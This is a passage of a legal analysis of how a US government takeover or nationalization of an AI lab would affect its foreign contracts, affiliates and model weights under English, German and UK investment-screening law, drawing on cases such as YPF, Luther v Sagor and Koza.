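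After the Second Circuit refused to rehear the case (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To Rehear $16B YPF Argentina Ruling*), the investors asked the US Supreme Court on 30 September to take it. Burford also turned to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration (Punto Biz, *Juicio YPF*, 2026). In October Preska formally vacated the 2023 judgment and closed the case in the trial court (MercoPress, *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed*, 2026). Fifteen US states and territories backed the investors' request to the Supreme Court in November (Perfil, *Juicio por YPF*, 2026), and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December (Perfil, *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise*, 2026).

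The second ground for the reversal should worry a lab's partners most, because Argentina itself had written the public law that defeated the claim. That law applied because the investors' rights arose under Argentine law. A partner whose contract chooses New York or Delaware law would be exposed in the same way to whatever Congress enacted. Honeywell's experience suggests that a state may pay anyway when it needs something from the partner, but YPF's minority shareholders had nothing comparable to withhold.

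### Switching the clause off by statute

A nationalizing government can cancel exit rights openly. Britain did this in February 2008, when it nationalized Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had suffered a run the previous autumn. Article 12 of HM Treasury's *Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* prevents the takeover from having any of a long list of consequences under the bank's contracts. Among other things, nobody could use it as a reason to:

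- terminate a contract, or declare a default;
- demand early payment, or change the amount or timing of a payment;
- withhold a payment or refuse to lend;
- require collateral.

The list ends with "any other right or remedy", so the article also covers remedies its drafters did not list. Under the article, courts must also treat the triggering event as if it had never happened. The article applies to the contracts of companies in Northern Rock's consolidated accounts as well as the bank's own.

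Congress could put a similar article into a law nationalizing an AI lab. It would target the imaginary partner's call option, the licensor's right to terminate and the bondholders' right to repayment. The United States already took a similar approach in the 2008 law under which Washington took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That law lets their government-appointed conservator enforce most of their contracts despite clauses that would end the contracts when a conservator is appointed.

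These provisions are strongest when the legislature that passes them also controls the law governing the contract. Britain later made the Northern Rock technique permanent in the Banking Act 2009. When the Bank of England used the act to rescue a building society, its instrument excluded any override that would conflict with EU rules on payment settlement and financial collateral. Bank regulators have also worried that a foreign court might not apply another country's statute unless the parties had agreed to it. The big international banks have therefore signed a standard agreement accepting temporary limits on termination rights when a bank fails.

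### A US statute in an English court

English case law supports that worry. In 1927 a Greek mortgage bank issued sterling bonds under English law, and the National Bank of Greece guaranteed them. Greece later suspended payments on such bonds, and in 1953 it merged the guarantor into a new bank that took over all its rights and duties. A bondholder sued the new bank in England for unpaid interest.

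In *National Bank of Greece v. Metliss* (1958), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied Greek law to decide whether the new bank had succeeded to the old one, because that was a question about the existence and status of Greek companies. It applied English law to decide what the guarantee required, so the Greek suspension of payments was no defence and the new bank had to pay.

Greece responded with a law declaring, retroactive to 1953, that the new bank had never taken over these guarantees. In *Adams v. National Bank of Greece* (1961), the House of Lords refused to let that law defeat the bondholders' claims. Although Greece could create a successor company, it could not later cancel a debt governed by English law.

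The two decisions favour the foreign partner of a nationalized lab, though this is an inference because neither case involved a change-of-control clause. If Congress merged the lab into a federal corporation, an English court would probably accept the corporation as the lab's successor and hold it to the lab's English-law contracts. A provision in the US statute cancelling the partner's call option would not affect an agreement governed by English law. The UK Parliament could change that by giving effect to the US statute. It has created a procedure for recognizing foreign bank rescues, but none for AI companies.

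The partner would still need a court that could enforce its decision. If Congress had clearly said that the US statute applies even to contracts under English law, an American court would have to apply it. An English judgment would therefore be most useful against assets outside the United States, and a partner should check that its contract not only chooses English law but also sends disputes to the English courts or to arbitration.

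### When an American order excuses the lab

An operating order may forbid the lab to do what it promised, and English law sometimes excuses a party in that position. In *Ralli Brothers v. Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), a charterer had agreed to pay £50 a ton to ship jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with half due in Barcelona on arrival. Spain then capped the freight on jute at a lower rate. The Court of Appeal held that the charterer did not have to pay the excess, because the contract required payment in Spain, where paying it was now illegal.

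The rule depends on where the contract requires performance, so a ban in the country where a party has its headquarters is not enough to excuse that party. In 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, and the American bank Bankers Trust refused to repay a Libyan bank's dollar deposit of about $131 million in London. An English court held in *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1987) that English law governed the London account and that Bankers Trust could lawfully pay there, so the American freeze did not excuse its refusal.

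If Washington ordered the imaginary lab to stop serving a British customer, the lab would probably be excused if the contract required it to run the customer's work on computers in Virginia. If the contract called for service from a British data centre, the lab's position would be more like that of Bankers Trust. Many AI contracts let the provider choose where to run the model, so the customer could argue that the lab should have used a location where the service was still legal. That argument would fail if the model's weights, the files that contain its learned parameters, could lawfully be sent only from the United States.

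The contract may excuse the lab if government restrictions prevent it from performing. OpenAI and CoreWeave excuse each other for such failures, and a similar clause in the British contract would protect the lab wherever it had to perform. But an order against the lab would not usually make it illegal for the partner to use its own exit rights. A British partner exercising a call option over a company in Europe, for example, would be obeying its own country's law.

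### Defences in American courts

A partner that sued in the United States would face stronger defences. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the US government does not have to pay damages when a public and general act, such as a law or embargo that applies to everyone, prevents it from performing its own contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the government could not recover the money he lost when a government embargo on rail freight delayed delivery.

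The doctrine has limits. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government was held liable for breaking accounting promises to savings banks after Congress changed the rules, and several justices stressed that a law aimed mainly at the government's own contracts is not general. A statute singling out one lab's contracts might not count as general either. The defence also belongs to the government as a contracting party, so a nationalized lab that remained a separate company would normally have to rely on its contract or on the ordinary rule that excuses performance when a government order prevents it.

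Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies more directly. Nobody who complies with an order under the act is liable for "damages or penalties" resulting directly or indirectly from it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Unlike most of the act, the section has no expiry date. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million against an aircraft maker that had delivered jets late because military work for the Vietnam War came first. The court accepted that even informal government demands for priority could excuse a late delivery.

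If Washington used the act to claim a lab's computing capacity, a foreign customer suing in an American court would probably recover nothing for the lost service. But section 707 refers only to damages and penalties, not to termination or a partner's option to buy shares. Those rights should therefore survive, although no court seems to have decided this for a joint venture. The section also covers only orders under the act, so it would not have covered the June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models. And under the reasoning in *Adams*, an English court would not apply section 707 to a contract governed by English law.

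The customer could ask the US government for compensation instead, but *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) makes that difficult. Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but during the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia no compensation.

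### Suing abroad and collecting the money

In most disputes a foreign partner would sue the lab, which signed the contract, rather than the United States. Nationalization would give the lab little protection in England. Under the UK's State Immunity Act 1978, a state-owned company with its own legal personality is immune only for acts done in the exercise of sovereign authority, and failing to pay for a joint venture share is an ordinary commercial breach.

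A partner could sue the United States if Washington took over the contract or guaranteed the lab's performance. The 1978 act removes immunity for a state's commercial transactions and for contractual obligations it must perform at least partly in the UK. Buying or seizing the lab's shares would not by itself expose Washington to such a suit. The YPF investors could sue Argentina because the bylaws required whoever took control to make a tender offer, whereas a normal joint venture agreement binds only its signatories.

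Collecting from a state is harder than winning the case. English courts may seize a state's property only if the state has consented in writing or the property is in use, or intended for use, for commercial purposes. If the state's ambassador certifies that the property is not commercial, the court accepts this unless the claimant proves otherwise. American law protects foreign states' property similarly. In 2025 Judge Preska ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares to the investors, but the order lost effect when the judgment was overturned in 2026. WilmerHale points out that the Second Circuit did not decide whether the order had been correct.

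A partner with an unpaid €800 million put option would therefore want the lab to remain a separate company, because the partner could then try to collect from the lab's foreign bank accounts and shareholdings as it could from any other debtor's. If Congress made the lab part of a government department, those assets could become state property. In *Alcom v. Colombia* (1984), the House of Lords protected an embassy's bank account that paid for some commercial purchases, because the account was not set aside solely for commercial use. A former lab account that paid for both customer services and military work might be protected for the same reason.

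## Does a US nationalization law transfer property and companies abroad?

An act of Congress can transfer whatever a lab owns inside the United States, as well as the shares of a Delaware parent. It cannot by itself transfer a server in Britain, a British copyright or shares in a British company, because foreign courts generally do not recognize a state's seizure of property outside its borders. However, a government that owns the parent can still control its foreign affiliates through it.

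### Property at home and property abroad

The leading English case on a state's taking of property within its own territory is Luther v Sagor, a dispute over plywood. Luther, a company incorporated in Russia, had a mill at Staraja Russa, south of Petrograd. In June 1918 a Soviet decree declared large sawmills and woodworking businesses to be state property, and in January 1919 officials seized the mill and its stock. A Soviet trade delegate in London later sold about 1,500 cubic metres of the wood to Sagor, an American firm, which brought it to England. Luther sued to recover it.

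In *Luther v. Sagor*, the Court of Appeal (1921) ruled for the buyer. By then Britain had recognized the Soviet government, and the judges held that this recognition also covered the government's earlier acts. Luther argued that the decree was too immoral for an English court to respect. Lord Justice Bankes called this "a bold proposition" and accepted the decree as the policy that Russia's government thought best for Russia.

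The judges relied partly on American cases that had developed the act of state doctrine, under which a court will not judge the validity of what a foreign government does within its own territory. The UK Supreme Court has since extended the rule to executive acts, even those that break the foreign state's own law. If a president seized a lab without authority from Congress, the seizure might therefore be harder to challenge in an English court than in an American one. An English court would probably not ask whether *Youngstown* forbade the seizure, although it could recognize an American judgment that had struck it down.

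Courts treat property outside the taking state differently. Before the Cuban revolution, Peer, an American-owned group of music publishers, had acquired the rights to thousands of works by Cuban composers. A 1960 Cuban law let composers assign those rights again, and a Cuban state publisher relied on it to claim the UK copyrights. In *Peer International Corporation v. Termidor Music Publishers* (2002), the trial judge held that no foreign law could remove a title that English law had given, even to intangible property such as copyright. There might be a case for exceptions in a national emergency, but the judge thought only Parliament could create them.

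The Cuban side also argued for a public policy exception because the law was meant to help composers. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2003, as the Law Gazette's *Jurisdiction* reports. In *Bank voor Handel v. Slatford* (1953), an English judge had likewise refused to let the Dutch government in exile use a decree to take gold held in London, even though it was a wartime ally with good motives.

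American courts apply the same limit to other countries. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), a federal appeals court refused to let Iraq use a confiscation decree to collect the late King Faisal II's property in New York. If the US government claimed a lab's property in London by statute alone, it would be asking an English court to do what an American court refused to do for Iraq.

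### Why taking the parent is usually enough

Spain gained control of a company abroad in an easier way, by nationalizing its parent. In June 1983 it passed a law taking all the shares of Rumasa, a holding company owned by the Mateos family, and of Rumasa's Spanish subsidiaries. The law did not take the shares of Williams & Humbert, an English subsidiary that sold Dry Sack sherry, but Rumasa still owned that company, so Spain now controlled it through Rumasa.

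The new managers had Williams & Humbert sue the family in London, alleging that the family had diverted the Dry Sack trade mark to its own company in Jersey. Rumasa and two Spanish banks in the group sued over $46 million allegedly diverted from one of the banks. The family denied wrongdoing. It also wanted to argue that, even if the allegations were true, an English court should reject the claims because they were an attempt to enforce Spain's expropriation in England.

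In *Williams and Humbert v. W. & H. Trade Marks* (1985), the House of Lords agreed with the trial judge that it made no difference who owned the shares. Spain's law had already taken effect in Spain, so an English court had nothing left to enforce, and Williams & Humbert was pursuing its own rights under English law. The trial judge had considered the answer obvious, but one of the three appeal judges found the question harder and dissented.

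Lord Templeman explained the distinction using a railway line as an example. If Britain tried to seize the line from Dieppe to Paris, the line's ownership would not change. If Britain instead took all the shares in an English company that owned the line, Britain would own the company, and the company would still own the line. France could still take the line under its own law.

The same steps would work for the imaginary lab. Delaware law treats stock in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, even when the investor lives in Tokyo. Congress could therefore transfer the parent's shares to the Treasury, which would elect a new board. That board could use the parent's votes in the UK company to replace its directors. Leaving aside foreign investment screening, nobody in Britain would need to approve any of this.

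A recent Turkish dispute suggests how hard it is to resist a parent company's state-appointed directors in the English courts. Koza Altin, a Turkish gold-mining company, owns all the ordinary shares of an English company, Koza Ltd. In 2015 a Turkish judge put Koza Altin under trustees during a criminal investigation of its founding family, and a state fund later took over the power to appoint its directors. Akin Ipek, who ran Koza Ltd, asked the English courts not to recognize those directors, arguing that their authority derived from a corrupt judgment.

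The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Koza Ltd v Koza Altin* (2022). By then the directors owed their positions to a Turkish decree and the fund's decisions, and the act of state doctrine covered both. The doctrine has an exception for grave breaches of human rights or international law, but the examples are extreme: the Nazi law that stripped Jews of German citizenship and Iraq's seizure of Kuwaiti airliners. The court noted that it had earlier refused to extend the exception to expropriation without compensation.

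The court also distinguished foreign statutes from foreign judgments, which English judges are more willing to examine. They can ask whether the foreign court was corrupt or denied someone a fair hearing. An act of Congress would therefore give Washington a safer basis for controlling foreign affiliates than a receiver appointed in contested court proceedings.

### The German doctrine of the split company

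German courts have been less willing to let a state reach foreign assets by taking shares. After the Second World War, communist governments in the east seized many companies that still owned property in West Germany. The courts treated such a company as surviving in the west under its old owners. German lawyers call this survivor the split company (*Spaltgesellschaft*) and the part the state held the remainder company (*Restgesellschaft*).

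A government might try to avoid that result by taking the shares and leaving the company's assets alone. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this in a January 1956 case about a company with one owner. According to the official headnote, published by Haufe, expropriating the owner's property does not extend to the owner's membership in the company to the extent that the company has property outside the expropriating state's power.

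The doctrine has also come up in disputes with a Western government. *Confiscation of Assets of German-controlled Company in the Netherlands Case*, a 1960 German ruling, involved a Dutch company whose shares the Netherlands had confiscated as enemy property. Someone in Germany owed the company money, and the court had to consider whether the debt now belonged to a "severed company" representing the former shareholders.

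Three conditions generally have to be met before shareholders can rely on the doctrine:

- The state has taken all or nearly all of the shares.
- The company has property outside that state.
- The old owners have not received compensation.

Austria has a similar rule. Its Supreme Court, the OGH (1961), treated a confiscation of shares like a confiscation of the company's assets where taking the shares was merely a disguise and left the state as sole shareholder. In 1967 the OGH added that a right to compensation does not count until the state has paid.

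The doctrine usefully prevents a government from avoiding the territorial limit by changing the form of the taking, but it also makes the company harder to deal with. Suppose the imaginary joint venture is in Germany and Congress takes the parent without paying. The old investors could claim that a split company owns the parent's half of the venture, while the US government's board claimed the same half for the original parent. The local partner would not know whose votes to count or whom to pay. If other countries adopted the doctrine, local partners there might face the same problem.

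### Foreign affiliates that escaped

Paribas, a French investment bank targeted by the same nationalization programme that led to Honeywell's buyout, protected some of its foreign businesses by moving them out of its control before the state took it over. Paribas controlled a Swiss bank, Paribas Suisse, and a Belgian holding company, Cobepa. In the autumn of 1981, before the law passed, a Geneva holding company called Pargesa offered its own shares in exchange for those of Paribas Suisse. Pargesa's backers included the Belgian investor Albert Frère and the Canadian Paul Desmarais. Paribas had let its stake in Paribas Suisse fall below half, so Pargesa could gain control. Cobepa also came under Pargesa's influence.

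When France nationalized Paribas in February 1982, it did not gain control of the two foreign companies, because they had already changed hands. The plan therefore did not depend on a foreign court refusing to recognize the nationalization. In January 1982, France's Constitutional Council had accepted that the nationalizations might have limited effect abroad, but held that this did not restrict parliament's power to enact them.

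An AI lab could try something similar while Congress debated a bill. It might sell a majority of its UK company to friendly investors, or have that company issue them new shares. Congress could respond by banning such deals from the day the bill was introduced. A ban would deter American directors, but it might not take the shares back from a foreign buyer who already had good title under English law. The lab would also need the right to export any model weights it wanted the UK company to keep.

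Court rulings prevented the transfer of Yukos Finance, a Dutch subsidiary of the Russian oil company Yukos. A Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006 and appointed a liquidator, who auctioned the shares of Yukos Finance in 2007 to a Russian company, Promneftstroy, for $307 million. Spain had relied on owning the parent to control the foreign affiliate, but the Yukos liquidator sold the affiliate itself, so the buyer needed Dutch courts to accept the liquidator's authority.

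The Dutch courts took more than a decade to settle on a reason for refusing to recognise the Yukos bankruptcy. According to Ashfords' *Dutch Supreme Court confirms Yukos bankruptcy cannot be recognised in the Netherlands*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held the sale invalid in 2010 solely because a foreign bankruptcy has only territorial effect. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2013. The appeal court refused recognition again in 2017, this time because the bankruptcy violated Dutch public policy, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2019.

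The Supreme Court's own summary, *Russian court's declaration of Yukos Oil bankruptcy not recognised in the Netherlands*, describes how the Russian authorities engineered the bankruptcy with extremely high, illegitimate VAT demands and fines, and gave Yukos no chance to defend itself properly. Promneftstroy therefore never became the owner. The judges described refusing recognition as an extreme measure, so the case would be of little use against an American statute that openly nationalized a lab and paid for it. It would be more relevant if the US government used punitive tax bills to bankrupt a lab and then sold its foreign subsidiaries.

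Koza Ltd has partly escaped state control through a special share. In September 2015, ten days after police searched the group's headquarters in Turkey, the company issued two shares that carried almost no economic rights but gave their holders a veto over appointing or removing directors. Ipek still holds one of them. The High Court's *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor* (2025) recorded that the state-controlled parent had been shut out of the board for nearly a decade. By then, the dispute over control had led to 25 applications and 17 High Court hearings.

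The parent asked the court to wind up Koza Ltd without a full trial and failed, according to Maitland Chambers' *Jason Mitchell appears in successful opposition to summary judgment*. The parent says the share is invalid, but the court assumed for that hearing that it was valid. One difficulty with the request was that the parent could still direct the company's sole director by special resolution on most other matters. A similar share in a lab's UK company could keep the US government's nominees off its board, but wouldn't necessarily stop the government from influencing the company.

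### Shares, assets and model weights

Whether the government took the lab's shares or its assets would therefore matter a great deal abroad. The table applies the rules to the imaginary lab, assuming it also has a copy of its model weights on a rented British server. The results are inferences from the cases, since no court has applied these rules to an AI lab.

| Interest abroad | Congress takes the parent's shares | Congress takes the parent's assets |
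|---|---|---|
| UK company | Washington controls it through the parent | The old parent keeps the shares, which are British property |
| Half of the EU joint venture | Washington controls it through the parent, unless a court recognizes a split company | The old parent keeps its half |
| Technology licence | The parent keeps it | Depends on where the licensed rights are located, and probably on the licensor's consent |
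| Gulf contract | The parent keeps it | Probably stays with the old parent, because the supplier is in the Gulf |
| Weights on a British server | Washington controls them through the parent | The old parent keeps whatever rights it had in that copy |

A law that took only the assets could leave the old investors with a working business overseas. The parent would lose its American data centres and staff, but it would still own the UK company and half of the joint venture. Congress could avoid this by taking the shares in the parent, as Spain did.

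The US government might instead order the lab's executives to sign over the foreign assets. An English court could look beyond the signatures to the order behind them. *City of Gotha v. Sotheby's* (1998) concerned the ownership of a painting from eastern Germany, where the authorities had dissolved the foundation that once owned it. The High Court took the view that English law would not recognize the dissolution if it was really an expropriation of property abroad. An English court might object to merging the lab into a federal corporation for the same reason. However, English courts accepted the Greek bank in *Metliss* as a successor, and that bank had taken on its predecessor's debts as well as its property.

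Unlike plywood, model weights can be copied, so the US government could take a copy in Virginia while another stayed in Britain. The American copy would let the government use the model. But a statute transferring the model to a federal agency should not, by itself, oblige a British data centre to delete its copy or hand it over.

It is less clear what the old parent would own in Britain. English courts have traditionally refused to treat pure information as property, and a 2025 British act on digital assets largely leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify. The old parent might have to rely on trade secret law, any copyright in the weights and its contract with the data centre. If the lab kept the only decryption keys in the United States, the British copy could be useless without the US government's cooperation.

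An operating order would transfer no property. The parent would keep everything it owns abroad, and its existing directors would have to decide how to make the foreign affiliates comply. This would be easy in the UK company. Under the standard articles that many English companies use, shareholders can direct the board by special resolution, which takes three-quarters of the votes, and the parent has all of them. The parent has only half the votes in the joint venture, so it could not pass such a resolution alone if the venture had similar rules. The US government could threaten the parent with penalties at home, but it could not expect a European court to enforce the order against the venture.

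### What compensation changes

In England, whether the US paid compensation would make little difference to who owns the property. Luther lost its wood even though the decree was confiscatory, so an American taking of American shares should be effective even if the owners dispute the price. Payment also would not extend the statute to property outside the US. The Cuban law in *Peer* took UK copyrights without compensation, as ICLR's *Peer International Corpn v Termidor Music Publishers Ltd* notes, but the courts based their decision on where the property was. An American law that paid full value for a British copyright would probably fail for the same reason. Whether international law requires payment to foreign shareholders is a separate question.

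Payment matters much more in Germany and Austria, because shareholders who have been paid for the whole company have little claim to keep its foreign part. A court case over the price of a lab as valuable as Anthropic might last for years, and under the 1967 Austrian ruling, an unpaid claim would not count as compensation in the meantime. Congress could reduce that risk by paying a large sum on the day of the takeover and leaving only the balance to the courts. The federal government already does this when it takes land quickly, by depositing its estimate of the price with a court and getting title at once.

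The Sanders bill would probably not create a split company, even though it would pay shareholders nothing for the new stock. The German doctrine applies only when a state takes all or nearly all of the shares, and the bill would take only part of each company. Seizing only Anthropic's control shares would also leave almost all the stock with its owners. The doctrine would be a serious risk mainly if the US government took an entire lab and paid little or nothing, which the Fifth Amendment is supposed to prevent.

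## Would a US takeover fall under the UK National Security and Investment Act?

English courts would probably accept the US government as the new owner of a lab's parent company, but the UK government could still review the change on security grounds under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The Act applies to trigger events, in which a person gains control of a qualifying entity or asset. The government can call in a trigger event, which opens a full national security review.

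Taking every share in the parent company by law would be a trigger event on almost any reading of the Act. Taking a 5% stake probably would not be. Taking exactly 50% of the votes could be a trigger event for the American parent but not for its British subsidiary. These are inferences from its text, because the UK has not yet had to apply the Act to the nationalization of an AI lab.

### Is the United States a "person"?

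The Act does not define "person". The UK's Interpretation Act extends the word to bodies of persons but does not mention foreign states. Section 54 of the National Security and Investment Act is weak evidence that "person" can include a foreign government body. It lets ministers share information with an "overseas public authority", defined as "a person in any country or territory outside the United Kingdom" with certain public functions. But that section is about regulators and investigators, not buyers.

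The Act's purpose is a better argument for treating a foreign state as a person. Otherwise, a foreign defence ministry could buy a British missile maker without review, while a private investor from the same country would need approval. British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown, but that presumption protects only the British state.

The Act exempts no foreign government, allied or not. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) states that the Act "applies equally to all acquirers regardless of origin". It also covers British buyers, according to the law firm Ashurst's *UK National Security and Investment Control Regime*. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that 23% of the call-ins in 2025–26 involved acquirers associated with the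 United States.

The UK has also used the Act on a company owned by a friendly state. In January 2024 it imposed conditions on e&, an Emirati telecoms group majority-owned by a UAE government fund. The group had built up a 14.6% stake in Vodafone and signed an agreement that gave it a board seat.

Section 6 of the Act lets ministers exempt acquirers with particular characteristics from the duty to notify in advance. Ministers could use it for allied governments, including the US, although they do not appear to have done so. The United States already exempts some British investors from parts of its own screening. A section 6 exemption would remove only the duty to notify, so ministers could still call in a takeover that worried them.

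### A foreign parent can qualify too

Under section 7, a foreign company is a qualifying entity if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. A lab that sells chatbot subscriptions to customers in the UK qualifies even if it has no office there. Clifford Chance's *The UK National Security and Investment Act* (2021) describes this reach as much wider than that of comparable regimes, most of which cover only investments in domestic companies or assets.

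The takeover of a Delaware parent could therefore be a trigger event separate from any change of control at the British subsidiary. The imaginary lab's EU joint venture would also qualify if it served British customers. But the UK may not want to go that far. The law firm Dechert notes in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) that the government has indicated it intends to focus on entities and assets based in the UK. The lab's British research company would then matter most, but a partial stake in the parent might not count as a change of control at that company.

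The UK would ask whether a particular person had gained control of the lab. The US government is a different person from the investors it would replace, so the lab could not defend itself on the grounds that it was American both before and after the takeover.

### Four ways to gain control

Under section 8 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a person gains control of an entity by acquiring "a right or interest in, or in relation to, the entity" that has at least one of these results:

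- The person's shareholding rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%.
- The person's voting rights cross any of the same lines.
- The person's votes become sufficient to pass or block any class of resolution.
- The person becomes able "materially to influence the policy of the entity".

The Act can apply without a purchase or a seller's consent. Shares that Congress transfers by statute should count in the same way as shares bought on a stock exchange, and so should new shares that a company issues to the Treasury to pay a tax.

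Material influence has no fixed percentage. HSF Kramer's *UK National Security Act 2021* (2021) says that it may exist at a low shareholding. Britain's competition authority, which applies a similar test to mergers, will look at stakes of 15% or more, and at smaller ones only in exceptional cases. In 2022 the UK government used the Act to review a purchase of BT shares that raised the telecoms investor Altice's stake from 12.1% to 18%, and let the purchase stand.

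If the US government bought 5% of an AI lab on the passive voting terms of its Intel stake, the UK would have a weak case that it had material influence. The UK could argue that the stake should be considered together with the US government's other rights, because section 8 counts influence that a person has "alone or together with other interests or rights". A right to see the lab's research plans before other shareholders, for example, would strengthen that argument. It is more doubtful that the US government's ordinary regulatory powers would count, since it had them before it bought the shares.

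A small stake could also be treated as a larger one if Washington worked with another investor. Under Schedule 1, people who share a common purpose in relation to a company each count as holding their combined stake. If Washington held 5%, a fund held 21%, and the two coordinated their influence over the lab's strategy, each would count as holding 26%, which is above the 25% threshold.

If the US government held exactly 50% of the parent's shares and votes, it would gain control of the parent on its own because its holding would rise from nothing to more than 25%. It would not cross the next threshold, which is more than 50%, but its power to block ordinary resolutions would also count as control. The UK could call in the takeover at the parent level without having to show that the US government could run the lab alone.

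If the US government built up its stake gradually, the UK would get several chances to review it, because moves to 26%, then 51%, then 75% would each be a new trigger event at the parent. Material influence counts only once, so if the first 5% already gave the US government that influence, a later rise to 20% would not usually be a new trigger event.

### From the parent to the British subsidiary

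Washington would own no shares in the British research company under any of the four routes. The Act deals with this through its rules on indirect holdings in Schedule 1 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. A person with a "majority stake" in a company counts as holding everything that company holds. There are four ways to have a majority stake:

- The person holds a majority of the company's voting rights.
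- The person is a shareholder and can appoint or remove directors who have most of the votes on the board.
- The person is a shareholder and controls most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders.
- The person has the right to exercise "dominant influence or control" over the company, or actually exercises it.

Indirect holdings count in full or not at all. If the US government held 60% of the parent, it would count as holding 100% of the British company, because the parent owns 100%. It would also count as holding the parent's entire 50% stake in the EU joint venture, although its economic share of the venture would be only 30%. Without a majority stake in the parent, it would count as holding nothing indirectly, however large its investment.

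The Sanders bill would give Washington half of the votes and half of the board seats. Neither is a majority, though a casting vote for one of its directors would give it a majority on the board. If Washington had no majority, the UK would have to show that it had dominant influence. Low turnout among the other shareholders would help the UK show this, and would also help a partner relying on a contract clause about the power to direct management. If the bill's 60% penalty applied, Washington would have a majority, and its holding in the British company would go from zero to 100% in one step.

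Seizing only a lab's control shares could have a larger effect in Britain than buying half of its ordinary stock. If the US government took only Anthropic's Class T stock, the Act's percentage tests might show no change for the parent company, because the Act measures shares by nominal value and counts only votes on "all or substantially all matters". But the government would be a shareholder able to appoint most of the board, which the Act treats as a majority stake. It would therefore count as holding any British subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owned.

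The Class F share would probably lead to the same result because it carries most of the general stockholder votes. The lab could dispute whether those votes cover "substantially all matters" when another class elects most of the board.

Whether the Act would cover a golden share would depend on the vetoes it carried. Under Schedule 1, a right that can be used only with someone's consent counts as belonging to that person. If the parent needed the US government's consent to vote its shares in the British company at all, the US government would count as holding those votes. A veto over moving the lab's headquarters would not have that effect, though a long list of vetoes could still amount to material influence over the parent.

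### Can an operating order be an acquisition?

A US order directing how a lab operates seems unlikely to count as an acquisition under the Act. Section 8 requires a person to acquire a right or interest, and a government that only gives orders does not buy anything. The words "in relation to" are broad enough to include a legal power to direct the company, but if they covered every such power, a safety regulator could count as an acquirer whenever its parliament expanded its powers. A British court would probably want something closer to a right over that particular company.

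For the British subsidiary, though, the UK could avoid that difficulty by relying on dominant influence over the parent. The argument has four steps:

1. Washington issues an order so extensive that it actually exercises dominant influence over the parent.
2. This gives Washington a majority stake in the parent. It needs no shares for this, because the dominant-influence test does not require the person to be a shareholder.
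3. Washington therefore counts as holding the parent's 100% of the British company.
4. Under section 10, a person who comes to hold something through Schedule 1 also counts as acquiring it. Washington has then acquired every share in the British company and has crossed all the percentage lines.

The dispute would be about the first step, and the Act does not define dominant influence. British company law uses the same phrase to decide which businesses belong in a group's accounts. In that context, actual influence is a looser idea than a *right* to exercise dominant influence, which means a right to give directions on operating and financial policy that the directors must follow, whether or not those directions are good for the company.

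The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic would not meet that standard, but an order putting officials in charge of the lab's customers and research might. The same is true under a change-of-control clause.

The lab could cite British guidance on a related subject, the public register of who controls companies, under which a regulator does not normally have significant influence just by doing its statutory job. The UK could reply that running a company is different from regulating it. It could open a review without first winning that argument, because section 1 of the Act allows a call-in when the minister "reasonably suspects" that a trigger event has happened.

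### Model weights as an asset

The UK could also examine the lab's assets. Qualifying assets include land, physical property, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act's examples include source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets. Model weights are not listed, but they fit the general description well.

Wherever the weights are stored, information of this kind qualifies only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people there. A model that runs in Virginia and answers questions from customers in Leeds would qualify, but a research model that the lab had never used in the UK or for UK customers would not.

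Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, more than before. "Use" includes altering, disposing of and destroying the asset. If Congress took the lab's weights but not its shares, the UK would have no change in the parent's ownership to review, but it could review the transfer of the weights. The same would apply if the US government acquired only the right to run its own copy.

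An order forbidding the lab to serve British customers would be harder to describe as an acquisition, even though the US government would be directing how the lab used its model. If such an order counted as one, any foreign export control on software that British firms used might be a trigger event. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by holding that a general legal power is not a right "in relation to" a particular asset.

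### Which events need advance notice?

Notifying the government is voluntary for most trigger events. The seller, the acquirer or the company may send a notice, and a lab that wanted certainty could do so if the US government took half of its stock. The UK government then has 30 working days from accepting the notice to clear the event or call it in for review. The Cabinet Office reports that the government met this deadline for every notified acquisition in 2025–26, when it received 1,324 notifications.

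An acquirer must give notice of a notifiable acquisition, which is one where it gains control through shares, votes or the power to pass or block resolutions, and the target carries on listed activities in the UK. Gaining material influence alone never requires notice. Acquiring an asset does not currently require notice either, although ministers could change that by regulation.

Notification is required only for companies with listed activities in the UK, so the parent and its subsidiary may be treated differently. Suppose the parent sells its models to British customers from the United States, and its British subsidiary does all its UK research. The US government's takeover of the parent could be a trigger event but would probably not be notifiable. The resulting change of control at the subsidiary could be notifiable. The table assumes that the subsidiary's research is on the list.

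| Route | The American parent | The British company | Compulsory notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% stake | Trigger event only with material influence | Probably no trigger event | No |
| 50% of the votes | Trigger event | Trigger event only with dominant influence or another majority stake | Only if the British company is affected |
| 60% under the Sanders penalty | Trigger event | Trigger event, counted as 100% | Yes |
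| All shares by statute | Trigger event | Trigger event, counted as 100% | Yes |
| Operating order | Doubtful | Trigger event only with dominant influence | Only if the British company is affected |

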